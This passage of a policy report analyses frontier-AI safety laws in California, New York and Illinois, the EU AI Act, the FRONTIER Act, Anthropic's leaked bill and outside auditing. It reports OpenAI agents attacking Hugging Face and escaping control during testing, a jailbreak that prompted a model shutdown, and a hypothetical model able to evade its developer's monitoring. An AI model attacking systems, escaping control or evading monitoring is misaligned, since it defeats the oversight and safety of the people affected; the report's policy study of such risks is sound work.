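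Illinois became the third state to pass such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, gives employees nearly the same protection against retaliation as California's law. But it lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders, so an employee would probably have to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill before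 final passage.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
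| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states. This makes relocation less attractive, since a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply with New York's act for any model it deployed in New York. Few developers would give up that market to avoid a reporting duty.

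### A framework that the company can rewrite

All three laws let the state enforce a company's own published framework. Under SB 53, a developer in California that ignores its framework now breaks the law as well as a promise. But the company still writes the framework and may change it.

Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of any model that could give expert help with biological weapons until its safeguards pass an outside test. A new model could give such help and its safeguards fail the test, while a rival is about to release a similar model. The company's leaders want to release theirs anyway without breaking SB 53.

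The company's leaders could delete the outside test from the framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, so the company could presumably just write that its competitors do not do this either. The wording also seems to let the change take effect before publication, so the model could be on sale for weeks before the public saw the new framework. An attorney general could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes a replacement, but it is far from certain that a court would agree. The leaders would still have to summarise the model's risk assessments and their results on the day of release. They could redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they described the kind of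 information they had removed and explained why.

Leaders who wanted to avoid these duties could prepare by writing a weak framework. It might say that the company "may delay release where appropriate", which no conduct could breach. Or it might let the chief executive approve exceptions, so that a waiver would count as compliance. The framework must also explain how the company decides when a modified model requires a new transparency report. A company that sets this threshold high can improve a model in many small steps without publishing a new report.

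The law still covers a company that quietly breaks its current promises or lies about keeping them, and it forces a company that wants to weaken its promises to do so publicly. Employees who know the real reason for a change can tell the attorney general if the official justification is misleading. These are real improvements over voluntary frameworks, but they would do little to restrain leaders willing to accept brief bad publicity.

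There is a serious case for letting companies write their own commitments. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A legislature that had fixed the required tests in 2025 would probably have chosen some that are now pointless. Companies would also make fewer promises if they could never withdraw them, and the most cautious developer would have bound itself most tightly.

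Three further rules would answer much of this without freezing the framework:

1. Minimum content. The law, or a regulator under it, would name the dangerous abilities that every framework must cover, require a definite response to each, and forbid open-ended exceptions.
2. Outside approval. A regulator or an independent verifier would have to agree before a company weakened a commitment.
3. Delay. A weaker version would take effect only some time after publication, say 90 days, and the old one would keep applying to models already in training.

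The delay is the easiest of these to apply, since it needs no technical judgement about the new text. In the example, it would also remove most of the reason for the amendment, because the rival would have released its model long before the amendment took effect. But a delay preserves only the commitments in the old framework, and a vague framework contains none, so the delay has to be combined with minimum content requirements. These requirements also reduce developers' temptation to commit to little at the start.

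Companies could still strengthen a framework immediately, which answers part of the possible objection that they sometimes need to change it urgently. But many revisions tighten one part and loosen another, so somebody would have to classify them. A sensible default would be to treat any doubtful change as a weakening until an outside body certifies that it isn't.

The rulemaking power of New York's new office might let it require advance notice of changes, since that is a kind of reporting, but a veto over them would probably need a new statute. The Illinois audits do not fill the gap either, because an auditor can certify perfect compliance with a weak framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check a company's compliance with its own standards.

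### A penalty worth eight minutes of sales

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals roughly eight minutes of sales. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation equals about 24 minutes, and each day's $1,000 penalty for a missing disclosure statement equals about half a second. Even the $30 million penalty that New York's legislators first passed would have equaled less than four hours of sales.

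In the earlier example, a developer of this size gained $280 million by skipping a safety test. Even if the attorney general were certain to sue and win the full amount, one penalty would recover less than 0.5% of that gain. SB 53 does not specify how a court should count violations. A release that broke several commitments might bring several penalties, but the state would need 280 of them to cancel the profit. The $1.4 billion needed to deter that breach is about 2% of a year's revenue at the same rate. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would at least grow with the company.

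Delaware law treats directors who knowingly cause their company to break the law as disloyal, even if they expect the breach to be profitable. Customers, insurers and government buyers may also avoid a company that a court has found in violation. These consequences probably matter more to most boards than the fine does. They do not apply to leaders who rewrite the framework before releasing the model, because doing so breaks no law.

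### Why the duty should follow the company

A safety law can attach duties to a model, a use or a company. A model-based law applies once a system crosses a technical threshold. A use-based law regulates what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays. An entity-based law regulates the developer's conduct as a whole, including security, internal research and the treatment of staff. The three state laws mix the model-based and entity-based approaches, since they cover a company because of the size of its model and then set its duties according to its revenue.

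One argument for the entity-based approach is that a model can cause harm before anyone puts it to a use that a law on hiring or medicine could cover. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing experimental models. The attorney general alleges that weak containment and poor monitoring caused the attack, and these are company practices that would carry over to OpenAI's next model. Technical thresholds also become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year from January 2027, but the 10²⁶ figure stays in force until the legislature changes it.

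Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions in venture capital and no product would escape the framework duty. California's legislature concedes in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A test based on research spending would cover the rich laboratory without revenue but not a small company that cheaply reproduces last year's most dangerous ability, so the law would still need a model-based rule for a few specified abilities.

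Defenders of use-based laws reply that most everyday harm depends on the user. A hospital can misuse a sound model, and the developer may never hear of it. This is a good reason to regulate hospitals as well as developers, but rules for users do not address a model that causes damage before anyone has bought it.

SB 53's duties attach to a company, which leaves a gap when its leaders move to a new one. Suppose a developer's leaders resign, found a company with new owners and license the old company's weights. The new company had no revenue in the previous calendar year, so it is not a large developer, and it would not need a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If it only ran the old model and trained nothing comparable, it might not even be a frontier developer. The affiliate rule would apply only if the two companies had a common owner or one controlled the other.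 Had OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft in 2023 under a similar law, Microsoft's revenue would have made it a large developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. A start-up founded by the same people would have been exempt from the large-developer duties for at least a year.

A successor clause could close the gap by making any company that acquired a developer's unreleased weights, or took on most of its research staff, inherit the developer's framework and duties from the first day. The clause would bind the new employer and leave employees free to change jobs. It would have to exclude people who download openly published weights, or thousands of hobbyists would count as successors. It might also deter a buyer from rescuing a failing laboratory, so a regulator could reasonably give such a buyer some months to adapt.

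The statutory duty is already fairly strong against investors. Even if shareholders replace every director, the new board will owe the same duties as the old one. Investors' best chance of avoiding the duty is to have the law weakened or displaced by federal legislation.

### Enforcement so far

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If that is right, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which is the kind of breach legislators wrote the act to address. But the Midas Project has no standing to sue for a penalty, so it could only publish its complaint and hope that the attorney general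 took it up.

A coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only California's attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, so the coalition needs another legal basis.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company four days later. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses them of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

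The complaint's title page lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute. The older laws are attractive to a prosecutor because he can use them to seek an injunction, a court order to act or stop. Under SB 53 he could have asked for a few million dollars at most, unless a court counted violations very broadly.

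From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on the reports received from covered employees. California legislators have already proposed new bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

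Bonta's complaint also shows how little an enforcer may learn from an uncooperative company. He had served subpoenas on OpenAI but had no right under SB 53 to send an inspector. By his account, the company replied with public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

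## Regulators with the power to inspect a developer and stop a model

The power to demand information, which the California attorney general used to subpoena OpenAI, is the weakest of four powers a regulator can hold over a developer.

- A power to demand information obliges the company to answer questions and hand over documents.
- A power to inspect and test lets officials, or experts they appoint, read internal records, question staff and run the model themselves.
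- Advance approval forbids the company to train, use or release a model until the regulator has agreed.
- A stop order halts something that the company was otherwise free to do.

The powers differ in who has to go to court and who bears the burden of proof there. Some laws let an agency issue a stop order itself, while others require it to ask a judge for one. The table shows the usual rules in American law.

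| Power | Who goes to court in a dispute | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | The regulator, if the company refuses | The request is relevant to a lawful inquiry |
| Inspection | The regulator, for a warrant, if the company refuses entry | Reasonable grounds or a neutral inspection plan |
| Advance approval | The company, if the regulator refuses | The regulator was wrong to find that the model falls short |
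| Stop order from an agency | The company, to have the order lifted | The agency acted unreasonably or unlawfully |
| Stop order from a court | The regulator, before anything stops | The danger is real enough to justify a halt |

A slow, understaffed or badly informed regulator will delay safe models if developers need its approval in advance, and will let dangerous models run if it can only issue stop orders.

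Advance approval also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and, to block a film, must itself go to court and bear the burden of proof. If judges applied that rule to models, advance approval would lose much of its advantage over a stop order.

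### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission three of these powers over "general-purpose AI models". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

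The Commission can request documents and information. If the responses do not show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, alone or with outside experts, and require access to it, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release.

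The Commission takes these decisions without asking a judge. A developer that objects must sue in the EU's courts, which does not automatically suspend the decision. But the main sanction for ignoring a decision to withdraw a model is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, more than the $1.4 billion needed to deter the skipped safety test in the earlier example. However, the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum fine for a company growing several-fold a year would be a much smaller share of its current sales.

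In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that mainly postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, but it would give the Commission's AI Office more authority over products that a developer builds on its own model. The enforcement powers have existed for only four months, too short a time to judge how the Commission would treat a developer that refused to cooperate. Meta had already declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, saying that the code went beyond the Act.

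The Act is weakest on models that developers use only internally. It applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and it largely exempts research and development before that. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers in California could argue that the Commission has no authority over that model.

### The models that Washington switched off in June 2026

The American government has stopped models without an AI statute. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon had alerted the government. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes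 the ban as abrupt.

So a determined government can act within days, and a company with Anthropic's resources will comply. The company also has little legal recourse, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions. Amazon, a large investor, supplied the information that an inspector would otherwise have had to find, which is odd because investors are normally seen as a threat to safety constraints.

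Export controls are still a poor substitute for a power to regulate safety. They restrict who may receive a technology, especially abroad. Anthropic presumably closed its models to everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones overnight. Such a control might not stop a company's American staff from using a model in their own offices, and it doesn't require the developer to fix anything.

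Opponents of regulation criticised the lack of a known standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the "escalation of government intervention" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). By October the administration had gone further. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for models under an unpublished framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A secret standard may well stop a dangerous model, but the company cannot plan for it, and the public cannot tell when officials have waived it for a favoured firm.

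### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would write such powers into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will then control both houses, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

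The bill sorts companies into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the same computing threshold as in California. It must report incidents and publish a transparency report with each release.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It needs a safety framework and a yearly audit, and must send the government summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
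- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verifier to assess its safety practices continually.

The spending test catches some rich laboratories that California's revenue test misses, though not one with no product at all.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time and read the verifier's unredacted report. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. Nothing in the bill expressly lets officials enter a laboratory or run a model themselves, so they would depend on the verifiers for that. Developers would have to register, but the bill gives no safety grounds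 for refusing a registration, so it does not require advance approval.

Its strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the risk is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
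2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
4. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

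Until there is a final order, a court may suspend the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore have to keep a model switched off for up to 45 days before a judge assessed the evidence.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The $280 million gain in the earlier example comes to about $9.3 million a day, so the maximum penalty would slightly exceed it if the government were certain to collect. The bill also provides for a court order, and for up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks the Secretary's order or procures a breach of it. The prison term would probably deter executives who could treat the fine as a business expense.

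An emergency order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps them. It would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If such a law had existed in 2023 and OpenAI's staff had taken a halted model to Microsoft, the order would still have applied. Investors could not escape the order by selling the company or splitting it up either. However, the order would not stop a team that left with only its knowledge from training a new model from scratch.

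Much depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm may be months away. A company would surely argue for a narrower meaning, and the bill gives a judge little guidance for choosing between the two.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought a June draft by the same sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The emergency power in the July bill partly addresses that complaint. But it leaves the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary and may then ignore the advice. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model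 on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from another improvised ban like the one in June, unless the government gave a different reason for it. It would also prevent any other federal official from acting on those grounds if the Secretary chose not to.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. No other agency or official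 could suspend a model.

The FRONTIER Act sets damage thresholds similar to those in Anthropic's draft, but it would keep the model switched off while the company prepared its case, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model run while the government prepared one.

Critics attacked the court requirement and how little evidence the court would get. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer pointed out that it would make models much harder to block and would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An evaluator that learned of an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but one chosen for its leniency is less likely to look for such a risk.

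Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since four months earlier officials had forced two of its models offline without one. A judge with a lifetime appointment is also harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. These are good reasons for quick court review, which the FRONTIER Act makes developers wait too long for, but they are not reasons to keep the model running in the meantime. A statute could let the Secretary halt a model at once and require a judge to confirm the halt within a week. This would protect a developer from abuse, though with a few days' delay.

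Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on displacing state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but made no such promise about the court requirement.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's public position had been stronger than its draft. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported, the company proposed a framework that included authority to block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei also wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He returned to these ideas on 30 November, six weeks after the leak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

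1. Developers would assess a model's risks whenever they begin to train it or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
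4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle drops the two features of the leaked draft that critics disliked most. It does not require an imminent risk, and its administrative process need not begin in court. For the fifth principle, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A model could cross a threshold only with matching safeguards. Parekh, a newsletter writer and former Goldman Sachs analyst, considers the two principles together close to a licence to train, which would mean approval in advance. Neither bill nor the EU's Act gives regulators that power.

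The speed limit is the most precise proposal. It would bar a model with much greater abilities than its predecessors from helping to build the next one until a waiting period had passed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, and Amodei calls the company's own steps experiments, so it could end them at any time. Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not object on that occasion to a pause the company had chosen, but they might react differently if a regulator imposed one for 90 days.

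Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report of December 2026, *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not be covered. It could still burden the next company to catch up with Anthropic, and Anthropic's specialists would have helped define the tests.

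The charge fits the October draft better than the November principles. Under the draft, federal officials could have acted against a developer only by persuading a judge, while the principles would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. But Amodei has so far published only an outline, whereas the leaked draft was a full bill. Legislators could reasonably accept the principles and have someone else write the bill.

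Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) share Amodei's aim but raise another criticism in *How to pace the US frontier*. They warn that limits based on judgements of risk are subjective, and so work less well under a malicious or incompetent government. An official could call a rival's model an unacceptable risk and a friend's model acceptable. A fixed waiting period leaves much less room for this kind of favouritism.

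### A deployment planned for Friday

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on Monday. On Friday it will start using thousands of copies to write and test code for the model's successor, and no customer will have access. One internal test suggests that the model can evade the developer's monitoring, but the developer's leaders consider the test flawed and deny any imminent danger.

| Instrument | Does it reach internal use? | Could it stop the plan by Friday? |
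|---|---|---|
| California's reporting duties | Yes, for information only | No |
| European Commission | Doubtful if the model is never sold | No, since an evaluation normally comes first |
| Export controls | Mainly access by foreigners | Perhaps in part, after a tip-off |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Yes | Yes, if the Secretary learns of the plan |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | It covers "use", perhaps including this one | Only if a judge finds an imminent risk within days |
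| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, for work on future models | Yes, without anyone's decision |

The FRONTIER Act provides the right power here, but the Secretary might well hear of the plan too late. The company's next summary of internal risks could be almost three months away. The test result is not a reportable incident, because the bill counts a model's deception as an incident only when it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. A very large developer's verifier might notice the result, but it would then have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, so a conclusion reached on Wednesday could lead to a referral on Saturday. An employee could also warn the government, though the bill does not protect employees from retaliation.

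If the Secretary did learn of the plan on Thursday, the leaders' denial would matter little, because a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order. The company would have to switch the model off before arguing about the test. Under Anthropic's draft, the same denial could decide the matter, because a judge would have only a day or two to choose between the government's one disputed result and a company that had all the experts who had worked with the model.

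A waiting period avoids this contest because nobody has to discover the plan or prove a danger. The leaders could still try to escape the wait by claiming that the model was not significantly more capable than the last one. A California bill, SB 27, leaves less room for that argument because its waiting period would run from the last change to a frontier model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). During that period, a very large developer could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not to automate AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

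When a waiting period ends, the company may go ahead even if the alarming result still stands, so someone must examine the model during that period and have the power to extend the halt.

### Thalidomide and use before approval

American drug regulators faced a similar difficulty around 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, could hold up the application without proving that the drug was harmful. She found the evidence of its safety incomplete and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. She repeated such requests for more than a year while the company pressed her to finish. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide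 to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

If the FDA had needed to show a court an imminent danger in 1960, it would have lost, because nobody yet had the evidence. But Kelsey's power covered only sales. Companies could give out unapproved drugs for research with hardly any supervision, and Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

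In October 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold and put the use of new drugs in research under the agency's supervision. Today a company must generally wait 30 days after filing its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial by placing it on hold.

Like Merrell's research programme, the internal use of a frontier model can do serious damage before a law focused on sales applies. A comparable rule would require a developer to file its test results 30 days before using a much stronger model internally. The regulator could inspect the model during that time and extend the wait, with written reasons, if a result was missing or alarming. The company could challenge an extension in court, but it could not use the model during the challenge. In the Friday example, the leaders would have to explain the test before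 using the model.

The comparison is imperfect because the FDA can rely on established methods for clinical trials, while experts still disagree about what a safety test of a frontier model proves. Critics of the FDA have long argued that slow approvals also cause deaths, and the same would be true of delaying an AI system that could speed up medical research.

Competition makes delay even more damaging. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and half of it. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. A 30-day wait would use up much less of the lead, and if the rule applied to every American developer, none would fall behind another by obeying it.

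## Licensed auditors and evaluators inside the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would rely on licensed verifiers to examine developers. There are four kinds of outside checks on a developer, and they require different access.

| Activity | What it involves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Comparing a company's conduct with a written standard, such as its own safety framework | Internal records, staff and systems, including unredacted reports |
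| Evaluation | Measuring what a model can do or tends to do | At least the model itself; for the most reliable results, also its weights and details of its training |
| Certification | Formally declaring that a company or model meets a standard | The full results of an audit or evaluation |
| Inspection | Examining a company under legal authority, whether or not it agrees | Entry without consent, ideally without warning |

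Evaluators can miss that a company skipped a test it had promised, and auditors can confirm that the company ran the test without checking whether the test was any good. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has been careful to distinguish the two roles. The earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

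A verifier mainly helps an enforcer learn of a breach and cannot bind a company on its own. If it finds a serious weakness, the company can ignore the finding unless a law or contract attaches a consequence, such as a duty to fix the weakness or the loss of a legal protection.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Under the House of Representatives' bill, a large developer's yearly audit would mainly check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework, much like the audit in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier could therefore fail a company that had kept every promise in a weak framework. But the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier that expected large benefits, such as new medicines,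 could approve a model despite a substantial risk of catastrophe.

The scheme would work in five steps:

1. Licensing. An applicant gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date and how well qualified its staff are. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses that independence, or if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, a verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.
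2. Conflicts of interest. Verifiers must report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The Under Secretary writes the detailed rules. The developer still chooses its verifier.
3. Access. The developer must provide unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the verifier reasonably needs. It may impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the verifier must describe any important limit on its access in its report.
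4. Reports. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company cannot soften the text first. If the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so in a supplemental report.
5. Response. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response with the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

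The access rule is a little weaker than its sponsors suggest. Rep. Trahan's office describes access "at any time", but the bill requires "timely access upon request", and a company could argue for weeks about what counts as timely.

After an adverse report, the government and the public would know that a licensed expert considered the safeguards inadequate, but the company would not automatically have to stop anything. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but none for having inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much of the scheme's strength would depend on those rules. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order, only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

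The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small nonprofit could hardly take on this work if one disaster might bankrupt it, but the immunity also means that a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

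Anthropic's leaked draft would drop the licence requirement. According to Stanciuc, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same payment rule for its yearly compliance audits. The rule bars developers from paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, though under the FRONTIER Act a lenient verifier could at least lose its licence.

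Other proposals would turn private bodies into regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggests that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make joining voluntary. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from tort liability, meaning claims for compensation, when customers misused its models. The government would authorise and oversee several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and prefers testing several approaches against one another to picking one now.

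Under this scheme, a developer that lost its certificate after a bad finding would also lose its legal protection, without an official having to act. Investors would then have a financial reason to keep the constraint, which is unusual. But leaders determined to proceed could leave the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits. The protection also covers only misuse by customers, so it would give a developer little extra reason to contain its own agents during testing.

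Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", in which private regulators attract customers by asking less of them. This risk exists wherever companies choose their own inspectors, and researchers have measured it in another industry.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this arrangement with an alternative at 473 factories over two years.

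The researchers left 240 factories under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' honesty, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory over the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

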